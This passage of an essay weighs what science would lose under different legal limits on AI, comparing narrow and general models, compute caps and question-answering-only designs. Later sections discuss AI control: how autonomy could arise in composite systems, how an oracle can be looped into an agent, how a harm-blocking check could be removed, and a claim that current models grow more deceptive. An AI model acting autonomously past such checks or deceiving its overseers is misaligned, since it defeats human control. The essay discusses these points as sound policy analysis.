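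The team then gave the agents gget virus, a program that retrieves the data by fixed rules. Every agent's accuracy rose above 90%, and the best reached 99.7%. The differences between the agents became much smaller, so a cheaper or older model with this tool could do the job almost as well as the newest. Luebbert expects the benefit to shrink as models improve, but thinks a fixed program will still be cheaper and easier to check.

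The tool in this case was ordinary software, not a narrow AI model. It made the general model more reliable at a step with a single right answer, where an error can spoil everything that follows, but it did not help anyone think of a hypothesis.

### What these cases leave out

The success rates look encouraging:

| System | Tested | Successful | What counted as success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
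| Halicin network | 99 | 51 | Stopping *E. coli* from growing |
| Antibiotic design programs | 24 | 7 | Acting against the chosen bacteria |
| GPT-4, first round | 12 | 3 | Scoring above both positive controls |
| GPT-4, second round | 4 | 3 | A positive score |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia, with expert guidance | 5 | 3 | Reducing the survival of leukaemia cells |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia, without it | 3 | 1 | The same |
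| Co-Scientist, liver fibrosis | 3 | 2 | Reducing fibrosis in model livers |

These figures can't show which kind of model is better, because the tasks and the standards of success differ. The samples for the general models are also tiny, and three successes out of five are consistent with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. In the leukaemia test, oncologists chose those five from a list of 30, so they deserve some of the credit.

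The halicin result is the most informative because Stokes and colleagues also tested compounds that the network had ranked lowest. Of the 99 top-ranked compounds, 51 inhibited bacterial growth, compared with 2 of the 63 lowest-ranked, which shows that the ranking was useful. The main reports on Co-Scientist and Robin describe no such test of low-ranked candidates, so we can't tell from them how many drugs would have worked if the researchers had chosen them at random.

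Failures are also less likely to be published. A team whose system suggests ten useless drugs may try another disease or never publish. Gottweis and colleagues analysed 203 research goals by computer but report laboratory tests for only three areas. Ghareeb and colleagues used Robin to generate hypotheses for ten further diseases but report no laboratory results for them. The published successes are therefore a selected sample, although the untested ideas were not necessarily bad. Published successes from narrow models are selected in the same way.

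The hypotheses that succeeded for the general systems were also modest. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) notes that the papers on Co-Scientist and Robin contain only biological data and mostly propose that a certain drug will work for a certain disease. These ideas drew on medicine and biology, so a model with broad knowledge of those fields and little else might have found them too. The cases are better evidence that models benefit from being able to do many kinds of task, such as reading papers, choosing a test and interpreting data, than that they need knowledge of many fields.

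A fairer comparison would give a general system and a specialised predictor the same disease, drug library and number of laboratory tests, and would also test drugs chosen by experts and drugs chosen at random. None of these studies made such a comparison, although it should be feasible for a question like the one about leukaemia. It would be harder if the systems started with only the name of a disease, as Robin did, because someone would have to choose a mechanism, design a test for it and measure the effects of a few thousand molecules before a predictor like the halicin network could be used.

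## Whether a narrow model can be trained without broad data

A laboratory can use a narrow model without caring how it was made, but its origin would matter a great deal if a law banned general models, because many scientific specialists start out as general models. C2S-Scale, which identified a drug that could expose tumours to the immune system, began as Gemma 2. Bao and colleagues built their field-specific judges from Qwen3-14B, and He-Yueya and colleagues their 4-billion-parameter insight model from Qwen3-4B. These models show that a specialist can do the job, but not that developers could have made one without broad data. AlphaFold and the halicin network are better evidence for narrow training, because they learned only from proteins and molecules.

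### Skills built from simpler skills

In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark looked for cases where narrow training fails. They are sympathetic to narrow models, which they think may be cheaper and safer. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre.

Their test uses parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or an even number of 1s. The string 1011 contains three, so its parity is odd. In the test only some positions count, and a neural network has to work out which ones from examples with the right answers. A miniature version has two simple tasks and one composite task:

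- **Task A** is the parity of the first and third bits. In 1011 these are 1 and 1, so the answer is even.
- **Task B** is the parity of the second and fourth bits. These are 0 and 1, so the answer is odd.
- **The composite task** is the parity of all the bits that A and B use. Here the answer is odd.

Anyone who can do tasks A and B can easily do the composite task, because an even number plus an odd number is odd. A few extra bits at the start of each string indicate which task to do.

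The experiment by Michaud and colleagues used 64 bits and four simple tasks that each depended on four positions, so the composite task depended on 16. They trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, and none learned it from two billion examples. When they added equal amounts of the four simple tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task, typically within 200 million examples.

The composite task is hard because it offers no partial credit. A network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still does no better than chance, since the last bit is as likely to change the answer as not. There are about 5 × 10^14 ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. Networks don't try the choices one by one, but these numbers give a rough idea of the difference in difficulty. Training on the simple tasks as well provides the feedback on partial progress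 that the composite task lacks.

Michaud and colleagues think that a network's first layer learns the four simple parities and its second layer combines them. This can't be the whole explanation, because networks with only one hidden layer still learned the composite task in 19 of 40 runs, though much more slowly.

They call the task "fairly contrived" and don't know whether real tasks show such strong effects. They also point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a huge body of text. The added training had limited breadth, since all four simple tasks were components of the composite one. The experiment shows that a network may need to practise the prerequisites of a skill, but it doesn't show that unrelated subjects help. A chemistry model may need arithmetic and ordinary English to follow a paper, but probably not Roman history. Nobody has a list of the prerequisites for writing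 a good hypothesis.

### Cutting a specialist out of a general model

If some skills require broad training, a developer could train one general model and then make small specialist models from it. Michaud and colleagues compared two ways of doing this, pruning and distillation, against training from scratch on narrow data. Pruning deletes parts of the general model and retrains what is left on the narrow task. Distillation trains a new, smaller network to imitate the general model's outputs.

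The researchers first tried to make small networks that recognise handwritten even digits, starting from a network that recognised all ten digits. To reach 97% accuracy with a network of a given size, pruning needed fewer examples than the other methods, and only pruning worked consistently with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. In a second test, on predicting Python code, pruning and retraining Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model with about a billion parameters, took much less data than distillation or training from scratch.

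Michaud and colleagues call these findings tentative, partly because they didn't tune the settings for each size of language model. The comparison also leaves out the data originally used to train Llama. Pruning takes few resources once a general model exists, but someone has to build that model first.

It is also unclear how narrow a pruned model is. In the Python experiment, once the models were retrained, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. Llama's skill at Python therefore doesn't seem to be confined to one part that a developer can cut out. After the parity networks were pruned, a little retraining often brought back some of an unwanted skill, although an extra round of training that penalised unnecessary connections removed it. Michaud and colleagues didn't check what else their pruned Python models could do.

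Their results do not show whether a general model's ability comes from many separate skills or from a single method that works on everything. If it comes from separate skills, developers should in principle be able to move the ones they want into a specialist model. If it comes from a single method, it may be hard to make a narrow model that is equally strong.

### How much a small model has read

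Qwen3-4B illustrates how little a model's size reveals about its breadth. According to the Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3 Technical Report*, every Qwen3 model learned from about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, including books, computer code and scientific text. The usual rule gives its training compute:

6 × (4 × 10^9) × (3.6 × 10^13) ≈ 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP

*Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) lists 3.63 billion parameters for this model, apparently leaving out the ones that turn tokens into vectors. Using that count would lower the compute estimate to 7.8 × 10^23. Both estimates are about 4% of Aguirre's figure for GPT-4, so a compute cap near GPT-4's level would allow such a model, but both are also roughly 4,000 times his figure for AlphaFold.

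The estimate leaves out the other models used to train Qwen3-4B. The Qwen Team used earlier models to write trillions of tokens of training text and trained the smaller Qwen3 models partly by distillation from larger ones. A developer without access to larger general models might not be able to make a 4-billion-parameter model this good.

A single field has far less text. The neuroscience papers that Luo and colleagues collected from 2002 to 2022 came to 1.3 billion tokens, or about 1/28,000 of Qwen3's training data. Even the whole scientific literature is small by comparison. If Yang and Bing's ten million papers average 10,000 tokens each, they contain 100 billion tokens, less than 0.3% of Qwen3's 36 trillion. A developer could train a science-only language model on the same papers many times. The developer could also add scientific text written by a general model, but the science-only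 model would then depend on that model's broad training.

### The case for specialists

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that developers should stop aiming for generality. One of them is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. Their case for specialists runs roughly as follows:

1. No learning method is best for every possible problem, a result known as the "no free lunch" theorem. A method does well by suiting the problem it has to solve.
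2. Model size and computing power are limited, so a system that spreads them over many tasks has less for each.
3. Tasks can interfere with one another. If two tasks pull the same parameters in opposite directions, learning one makes the model worse at the other. This is called negative transfer.
4. AlphaFold made dramatic progress by concentrating on one scientific task.

They conclude that a system for working out how proteins fold should not also have to fold the laundry.

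The theorem supports this less than it seems to. It covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern, whereas the sciences share mathematics and physical laws, so one method might suit them all. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, and that a general system might match a specialist if it contained specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. They also say that adapting to many tasks takes generic knowledge, which a model can learn from large amounts of unlabelled data. Their argument therefore supports building systems that specialise in particular tasks, but not training them only on narrow data.

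*Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes MatRIS-MoE, a model with specialised parts of this kind. It calculates the forces between atoms in molecules, crystals and catalysts. Covering such varied chemistry takes a larger model, but only a few of its parts run for any given element, which limits the computation needed to use it.

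Another argument for specialists concerns model design more than training data. In *The Illusion of Replacement*, Rezaee (2026) reviewed 186 papers to see whether language models can replace models designed around the structure of their data, and found no evidence that they can do so in general. In one study, researchers removed the language model from three well-known forecasting systems, and the much smaller systems that remained did as well or better. In another, describing the same network of connections in different words changed a language model's accuracy by between 4.8 and 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. But a model with a specialised design can still be trained on broad data. TabPFN, one of the strongest non-language models in the review, was trained on a huge range of artificial problems and can analyse tables from many fields.

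Comparisons of finished science models with general ones have given conflicting results. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), which tests reasoning about images of experimental evidence, 24 general models averaged 37.3% and four science models averaged 25.0%. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports that a trillion-parameter science model beat proprietary general models at specialised scientific tasks. *S1-Omni* (2026) reports that its science model won 95.5% of eligible comparisons with OpenAI's GPT models and 83.3% of those with Gemini models, on tasks such as predicting spectra and protein structures. The S1-Omni model has a shared reasoning core and separate output components for different kinds of scientific result, which probably helped on these tasks. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of breadth, because the models also differ in size and training.

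### What one science can teach a model about another

Shirley Ho is an astrophysicist who founded Polymathic AI, a research collaboration that builds scientific models. In *Building an AI Polymath*, Ho (2026) argues for a single model that covers all the natural sciences and learns from telescope images, sensor readings and simulations as well as text. Ho says that natural phenomena cross the boundaries between disciplines and that many fields share basic principles such as conservation laws. A model could therefore use what it learns in a field with plenty of data to do better in a field with little.

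Ho suggests a direct test in which developers train one model on field A and then on field B, train another only on field B with the same total compute, and compare how well they do on B. Ho reports that in early tests of this kind, training first on biological fluids or ocean simulations made a model better at aerodynamics and astrophysics, but gives no figures. Closely related equations describe all these fluids, so the result is weak evidence about whether training on astronomy could help a model with genetics. Ho admits that there is still no rigorous way to measure how much knowledge two disciplines share.

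Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Speaking the Language of Science*, provide some numbers. Their model, LOGOS, treats proteins, antibodies, small molecules, chemical reactions and porous materials as sentences in one artificial language. The training data came to about 45 billion tokens. In a preliminary experiment, they took Qwen3-0.6B, a small general model, and varied how much of its original training they kept before teaching it the new language. They then had it design molecules to fit particular proteins. Docking software estimated how tightly each molecule would bind, with a more negative score meaning a tighter fit:

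| What the model kept from its general training | Binding score |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | −6.91 |
| Only the vectors for individual tokens | −6.78 |
| The main layers as well | −7.21 |
| Everything | −7.43 |

Training on ordinary text thus gave the model a head start with molecules. The benefit came mostly from the main layers, which relate the parts of a sequence to one another, so the model may have learned something about sequences in general. But when Li and colleagues mixed more ordinary text into the scientific training, the designs got worse at all three model sizes they tried. They think a small model has limited capacity and that maintaining its general language skills uses some of it.

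Li and colleagues also found transfer between neighbouring sciences. They fine-tuned LOGOS to design molecules, find the places on a protein where a drug could bind, work out which ingredients would make a chemical, and invent porous materials. Fine-tuning on all four tasks together gave better results on every task than fine-tuning on each separately.

However, the model didn't connect two fields just because its training data covered both. A billion-parameter version trained on proteins and small molecules, but not on examples of how they bind, scored −3.57 at designing molecules. Adding binding examples improved the score to −6.25, and exercises in translating parts of proteins into chemists' notation for small molecules brought it to −7.64. The binding examples closely resembled the test, so their benefit is unsurprising. The translation exercises are more interesting because they contained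 no drug molecules and still helped a great deal. For cross-disciplinary work, data that puts two fields into common terms may be as valuable as more data from either one.

The largest version of LOGOS beat the best specialised model on three of these five measures:

| Measure | Best specialised model | LOGOS, 8 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designing molecules: binding score | −7.38 | −7.76 |
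| Finding binding sites: success on one test set | 72.0% | 66.5% |
| Ingredients of a chemical: first answer right | 60.8% | 74.8% |
| Ingredients of a chemical: right answer in top three | 80.6% | 75.6% |
| Inventing porous materials: chemically valid | 38.8% | 45.2% |

P2Rank, the specialist model that did best at finding binding sites, also produced the labels used to train LOGOS on that task, so the broad model depended on a narrow one. However, P2Rank needs a protein's three-dimensional structure, while LOGOS needs only its sequence. The binding scores deserve some caution because, as Wagen says, docking software is bad at predicting how strongly a molecule will bind.

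Transfer doesn't require training on language. Chemists train neural networks on quantum-mechanical calculations to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them. *UMA* (2025) pools about 500 million groups of atoms from molecules, materials and catalysts to train one family of models. *Optimizing Cross-Domain Transfer for Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) adds small datasets that link different kinds of chemistry, and reports that the resulting model beats other leading models of this type. As with LOGOS, data that links two areas seems to help a model apply what it learns in one to the other.

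Training on one field may also teach a model much of what it would learn from a second field, but not the other way around. *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2025) compares the internal features of a model trained on materials with those of one trained on organic molecules. The materials model's features could reconstruct the organic model's almost perfectly, with an error of 0.02, while the error in the other direction was 0.36. This is probably because materials contain many more chemical elements than organic molecules do. The result suggests that a varied field is a better starting point than a uniform one, although it measures what the models represent rather than how accurate they are.

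### Fields with enough data of their own

The advantage of earlier training can disappear when a task has plenty of data. AlphaGeometry2, a DeepMind system for olympiad geometry, uses a language model trained on computer-generated problems. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) compares two versions of the model with about 3 billion parameters, one trained on geometry from scratch and one trained on other mathematics first. The version trained on other mathematics first made better predictions early on, but after 200 billion tokens of geometry the two predicted equally well. Li and colleagues had less than a quarter as much data for all their sciences combined, so their models may not have seen enough for the advantage to disappear.

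Training from scratch is therefore most promising where computers can generate the examples, as in geometry, board games and simulations of atoms. It also works where scientists have spent decades collecting measurements in a standard form, as they have for protein structures. The amount of data needed depends on the task as well as the field. The halicin network needed only a few thousand molecules because it predicted only one property of each.

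Narrow models are harder to train well in fields that record most of their knowledge in prose. Luo and colleagues' small neuroscience model fell far short of the large general models, although a version with 774 million parameters did beat human experts. Where data is scarcer, models gain more from other fields. For example, Bao and colleagues' model for judging chemistry hypotheses did better when they trained it on ratings from all four of their fields. New combinations of fields have the least data, so broad training probably helps models for cross-disciplinary research the most.

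Nobody seems to have tried narrow training on a substantial scale for writing hypotheses in words. A fair test would train two models of the same size with the same compute, one on scientific text and one on text of all kinds, then fine-tune both on the same research questions. In 2024, Luo and colleagues planned a similar but smaller experiment in which they would add papers from a neighbouring field, such as psychology, to the neuroscience model's training data and see whether its predictions changed.

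## What science would lose under different limits on AI

A ban on general models is only one of the rules that governments could adopt. They could also allow general models but cap the compute that goes into training them, or allow even very large ones as long as they only answer questions. Scientists would get different help under each rule:

| Step | Narrow models only | General models below a compute cap | General models that only answer |
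| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Splitting the problem | People | People and models | People and models |
| Finding a distant idea | People, with search tools | Small models do well after training | Large models |
| Combining ideas | People | Small models do it less well than large ones | Large models |
| Judging the result | Predictors, where there is enough data | Small models, after training on ratings | Large models and people |
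| Testing it | People, with predictors and robots | The same, and agents can direct the work | People, with a model's advice |
| Joining the steps | People | People or agents | People |

A law could also combine these limits. Aguirre proposes compute caps for every system, and the strictest legal liability for systems that are autonomous, general and highly capable at once.

### Only narrow models

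Under the strictest rule, scientists would keep AlphaFold, the halicin network and simple search tools, but would lose any model that can read a paper on one subject and relate it to a problem in another. The loss would be small for questions in a standard form with plenty of data, such as which of 6,000 compounds stop a bacterium from growing. It would be much larger for a project like Robin's, which started with only the name of a disease.

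Even a single task may need broad knowledge. Aguirre gives the example of driving. A fairly small system can drive with reasonable reliability, but developers have to give it extensive knowledge of the world to make it safe enough for the road.

Narrow models can also be dangerous. Aguirre would probably put an expert virology system in a stricter regulatory tier even if it were narrow and passive. A rule based only on breadth would allow that system and ban a weak chatbot that summarises papers.

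### Two very different compute caps

Aguirre's main proposed cap is 10^27 FLOP for the total compute behind any model's output. No AI system had used that much when Aguirre published the essay in March 2025. A separate limit would stop any AI system from running faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. Companies would also have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, proposes a much lower cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which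 cost about $500,000 in total in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares several proposals, lists a further MIRI limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, the training a model gets after its main run.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Model or threshold |
| --- | --- |
| 2 × 10^20 | AlphaFold |
| 10^22 | MIRI: approval and monitoring begin |
| 8.6 × 10^23 | Qwen3-4B |
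| 10^24 | MIRI: prohibition begins |
| 3 × 10^24 | Qwen3-14B, by the usual rule |
| 4 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| 10^25 | Aguirre: reporting begins |
| 2 × 10^25 | GPT-4 |
| 10^27 | Aguirre: prohibition begins |

A developer using 36 trillion tokens of text, as much as Qwen3 was trained on, could train a model with about 4.6 trillion parameters under Aguirre's cap but only 4.6 billion under MIRI's. Aguirre's cap would easily allow the small models that did well at finding and judging ideas. MIRI's would prevent anyone from training another Qwen3-14B, the model that Bao and colleagues turned into a judge of hypotheses.

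MIRI's agreement would let people keep using existing AI, at least where it is safe. Its post-training limit is also generous for science. A laboratory could fine-tune a 14-billion-parameter model on about 1.2 trillion tokens, perhaps 12 times the length of the whole scientific literature.

The loss to science would therefore depend heavily on when the agreement began. If countries had signed it in November 2025, when Scher and colleagues published it, mathematicians would probably not have got the AI proofs of 2026. If countries signed it now, mathematicians might keep the models that produced those proofs, provided officials judged the models safe.

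A fixed cap also becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. Aguirre cites a finding that image recognition needed 2.5 times less compute each year for the same performance. If general models improved at that rate, a system that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^24 in about seven and a half years. Science would eventually get many of the benefits the cap had delayed, but the dangers would arrive at the same time. Scher and colleagues would prevent this by also restricting research on better algorithms, so the loss to science would last as long as the protection. They acknowledge that their agreement gives up beneficial capabilities and say a halt could last decades.

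Aguirre's speed limit would allow a great deal of research. Searching every pair of ten million papers for a connection would require 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP and take about 160 days. The limit might even permit something close to Amodei's millions of AI scientists. If a model performs two operations for each of a trillion parameters to produce a token, and each copy produces 50 tokens a second, one connected system could run a million copies. To prevent that, Aguirre would have to rely more on liability and safety rules than on the speed limit.

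### Many limited parts in one system

Aguirre's composite systems would combine several components, each well short of AGI, into a whole that is both highly general and highly capable, though no single component would be highly general. Some components might be opaque AI models and others ordinary programs. To look for a drug, for instance, one model could search the literature, another could predict a protein's shape, and a third could estimate whether a molecule is toxic.

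Aguirre wants the parts to exchange messages that people can understand, even if this is less efficient. Building such a system might take more engineering than training one huge network, but Aguirre expects compute caps to make the effort worthwhile by ruling out the huge network.

A composite system could still bring back the risk. If it is general and highly capable, it already has two of the three properties that Aguirre considers dangerous together, so its safety depends on whether it also has the third, autonomy. The system remains a set of tools if a scientist reads the toxicity estimate and decides whether to search the literature again, but it may be autonomous if a program makes that decision and thousands more over the following week, even though none of its parts is autonomous.

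Aguirre proposes two safeguards against this. People would make the important decisions, and developers would have to guarantee limits on whatever the system did by itself. A guarantee means a stated probability of failure and a good reason to believe it. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. In 2025 Aguirre thought such proofs were possible for quite short programs, and hoped AI would extend them to much more complex ones.

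When a surprising toxicity result points to a different part of the literature, a person or a model has to notice. If a person does this, the system can make only the connections that person can recognise. A model would need to understand all the fields involved, so one component of the system would have to be fairly general. That component might not have to be exceptionally capable, and a small general model with good specialised tools may be enough.

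People supervising such a system could also miss a gap between the parts, as Ought's judges did with film reviews. In research this could produce a false hypothesis, and in an autonomous system it could let through a harmful plan whose steps each look harmless.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, would keep AI general and highly capable but remove its agency. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Both estimate the uncertainty of their outputs.

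Developers would train a Scientist AI to give accurate probabilities, not to imitate or please people. Bengio and colleagues say that this training problem has a single best solution and that more compute brings the system closer to it. They therefore expect a Scientist AI to become safer as it grows, while they think current models become more prone to deception. If they are right, a low compute cap would limit how safe their design could become.

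They also argue that a system can design experiments without wanting anything. Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely. One predicts a 90% chance that blocking a certain protein will help cells survive, and the other predicts a 10% chance. Whatever the result, the experiment will shift the odds to nine to one in favor of one theory. An experiment for which both theories predict a 60% chance of success would leave the odds unchanged. Choosing between these experiments takes only arithmetic, and people can do the laboratory work. If the plan succeeds, a Scientist AI could contribute to every step except the physical testing.

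The Scientist AI proposal also raises the risk that predictions could influence events, such as an election forecast that changes how people vote. To prevent this, users could ask the system what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist. The design is still a research plan, so nobody knows whether a Scientist AI would match ordinary models at forming hypotheses.

As with Aguirre's oracles, the usual objection is that such a system could easily be turned into an agent. A programmer could write a loop that asks the model which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carries it out, reports the result and asks again. The loop would act even though the model only answered questions. Aguirre suggests training models to be bad at planning, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Either remedy could make the system less useful to scientists, because which experiment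 to run next is a question about what to do.

Bengio and colleagues would instead have the Scientist AI estimate the chance that a proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if the chance is too high. That could make an agent safer, but only if its builder includes the check, and anyone with an unrestricted copy of the model could leave it out. A rule that limits AI to answering questions therefore requires both a good design and control over who has copies of the model.

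For now, science might lose fairly little under a rule limiting AI autonomy. Robin succeeded without much autonomy. A system that only answers questions might have found the unit distance proof, since OpenAI's model needed no extra software to guide its search.

Laboratory work also still depends on people noticing things. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes Sam Rodriques of FutureHouse, whose laboratory took six months to discover that a project was failing because a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was interfering with a reaction. To find the leak, a robot would have had to notice an oily film in the dish. As robots improve, science would lose more from a ban on agents.

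### Javorsky on what holds back cancer research

Better hypotheses are worth less if medicine is mostly waiting for something else. Javorsky (2026), in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, argues that a lack of intelligence is not the main obstacle:

1. Medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and, by some estimates, only 73 days by 2020. Yet the number of new drugs that American regulators approve each year has barely changed, so more knowledge doesn't reliably bring more cures.
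2. AI needs good data, and cancer researchers don't have enough. AlphaFold succeeded because biologists had spent decades building a public database of protein structures.
3. Biology has no complete set of rules from which a computer could work out the answers. Cancer varies between patients and even within a single tumour, and most treatments that cure it in mice fail in people.
4. Companies don't develop every drug that works. Javorsky says that halicin has not reached patients because antibiotics make too little money.

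The argument about data is the strongest. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* explains that measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so a biopsy shows a tumour at a single moment and researchers can't watch the same cells evolve. No model can recover data that nobody collected. Javorsky adds that up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate, so a model trained on published papers also learns their errors.

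The argument from the growth of knowledge is weaker. If the literature doubles every few months, nobody can read more than a tiny part of it, and useful facts may be scattered across separate fields, as the facts about fish oil were. A model that reads widely should help most in that situation. The halicin example is also less clear than Javorsky suggests, because the 2020 study tested the drug in mice, and she says herself that drugs that work in mice seldom work in people.

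Javorsky wants more AI in medicine, but of a different kind. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, she credits progress so far to "bespoke models" that scientists built from carefully chosen data, not to ChatGPT. Her examples include programs that detect breast cancer in scans or predict whether a drug will be toxic.

But some of her proposals seem to need broader models. Her plan includes finding new uses for existing drugs, which Co-Scientist and Robin have done with general models, and using AI to "surface contrarian hypotheses". So even on her account, better ideas would help. She also limits her argument to biology and accepts that AI could greatly speed up mathematics and physics, where people know the basic rules.

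### Amodei's limiting factors

Amodei agrees with Javorsky more than the public argument suggests. Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
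- **Intrinsic complexity.** Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can.
- **Constraints from humans.** Clinical trials have to follow the law, and people are slow to change their habits.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing can travel faster than light.

The first three are the main obstacles in biology, according to Amodei. Unlike Javorsky, he expects intelligence to find ways around many of them. A new technique might let scientists learn from cells in a dish what they now must learn from live animals, or a new instrument might collect the missing data. CRISPR did something similar by letting biologists change a chosen gene and see what happens.

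In an essay replying to Amodei, McCarty argues that slow experiments are probably the greatest obstacle to biological research. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells can take a week, partly because biologists grow the DNA inside *E. coli*, which divides about every 20 minutes. One of McCarty's suggestions is to switch to *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes. This supports Amodei's reply, since a fact about marsh bacteria could speed up work on human genes.

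Jacob Kimmel, who runs a company that studies ageing, told Transformer that there is no practical way to scale up measurements of a primate's lifespan. A good idea might give scientists an earlier sign of ageing to measure instead, but they would still have to follow some animals or people for years to show that the sign was reliable.

### Speed and success rates

A simple calculation shows why the two sides reach such different conclusions. If a fraction f of a programme's time goes on forming hypotheses, and AI makes that part s times as fast, the whole programme speeds up by:

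speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Suppose generating hypotheses takes 10% of a research programme's time. Even if AI generated them instantly, the speed-up would be only 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11, so a ten-year programme would take nine years.

But better hypotheses can also raise the success rate. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, says that about 10% of the drugs that enter clinical trials succeed. If better hypotheses raised this to 20%, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. The table combines the two effects. Its figures are illustrative, and it assumes that the number of programmes under way stays the same:

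| Change | Length of a programme | Trials that succeed | Successful drugs per year, compared with now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 years | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| Instant hypotheses | 9 years | 1 in 10 | 1.11 |
| Better hypotheses | 10 years | 2 in 10 | 2 |
| Instant and better hypotheses | 9 years | 2 in 10 | 2.22 |
| The same, with all other work twice as fast | 4.5 years | 2 in 10 | 4.44 |

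The quality of hypotheses matters much more here than how quickly they are generated. A rule that let AI answer questions but not act as an agent could preserve most of the gain in quality, since a person can test a model's best idea in the laboratory. Agents would matter most in the last row, where AI also speeds up the experiments. Limiting science to narrow models would risk losing the gain in quality wherever choosing a good drug requires knowledge from several fields.

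No one knows whether AI can double the success rate. Transformer reports that no drug labelled as discovered by AI has reached the market. Teslo doubts that models trained mainly on cells and animals will learn to predict results in people. The models need data from human trials, so they can't improve much faster than those trials produce it.

A higher success rate might not bring many more drugs, either. Osteoporosis has an unusually good animal test, and 83.7% of its late-stage trials succeed, compared with about 58% across all diseases. Yet only two drugs for it remain in late-stage development. To show that a drug prevents fractures, a company typically has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion.

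Amodei answers that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, which is partly right. In a simple trial, the number of patients needed falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. But researchers may have to follow each patient for just as long. COVID vaccines won approval in nine months partly because infected people fall ill within days, whereas Javorsky says most cancer trials need five or six years.

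### Who bears the cost of delay

If a limit does slow down medicine, some people will die who would otherwise have lived. Aguirre accepts this, but argues that waiting keeps the option of AGI open and that "almost everyone" would still share the benefits. After a catastrophe, nobody would be left to benefit or to try again.

The phrase "almost everyone" is reasonable for a short delay. About 150,000 people die each day, so around 550 million would die during a ten-year delay, or roughly 7% of the people now alive. The phrase is much less reasonable for a halt of several decades, which Scher and colleagues consider possible.

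Even a small slowdown could lead to many deaths. Cancer kills more than 188,000 people a week, according to Transformer, or nearly 10 million a year. Suppose a complete cure is 20 years away and generating hypotheses instantly would make the work only 1.11 times as fast. The cure would arrive two years earlier and, if it reached everyone, could prevent up to 20 million deaths. People who want to move fast call such victims of delay an "invisible graveyard". But a limit on AI causes only the deaths that the forbidden systems would have prevented and the permitted ones would not.

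In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive will die without a great advance in medicine, so on this view people should often accept even a high risk of catastrophe. According to the abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the best approach is often to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before using it fully. MIRI wants a much longer delay.

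The comparison with surgery works best for people who have little time left. Suppose, again with invented figures, that AGI would bring cures for ageing, and that waiting ten years would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5%. A 40-year-old with a 97% chance of surviving the decade would have a 92% chance of living to see the cures by waiting, and 90% by going ahead now. An 80-year-old with a 40% chance of surviving the decade would have a 38% chance by waiting, and still 90% by going ahead. If waiting did not reduce the risk, both would have a better chance by going ahead.

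Bostrom's analysis takes a "person-affecting" view, which considers the interests of people who already exist. Anyone who also counts future generations has a much stronger reason to wait, because extinction would prevent those generations from ever living. Some people would also be deciding to go ahead on everyone else's behalf, whereas a patient normally consents to surgery. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in the present circumstances, and fears being killed by AI before the age of 65.

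Some people with much to gain from faster cures would still rather wait. Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley who was once Amodei's mentee, carries a mutation that gives her about a one in four chance of breast cancer. Transformer quotes her as willing to "wait a little longer for a cure", and even to lose her fertility, if that allows more care with AI. Others may reasonably choose differently, especially if they are already ill.

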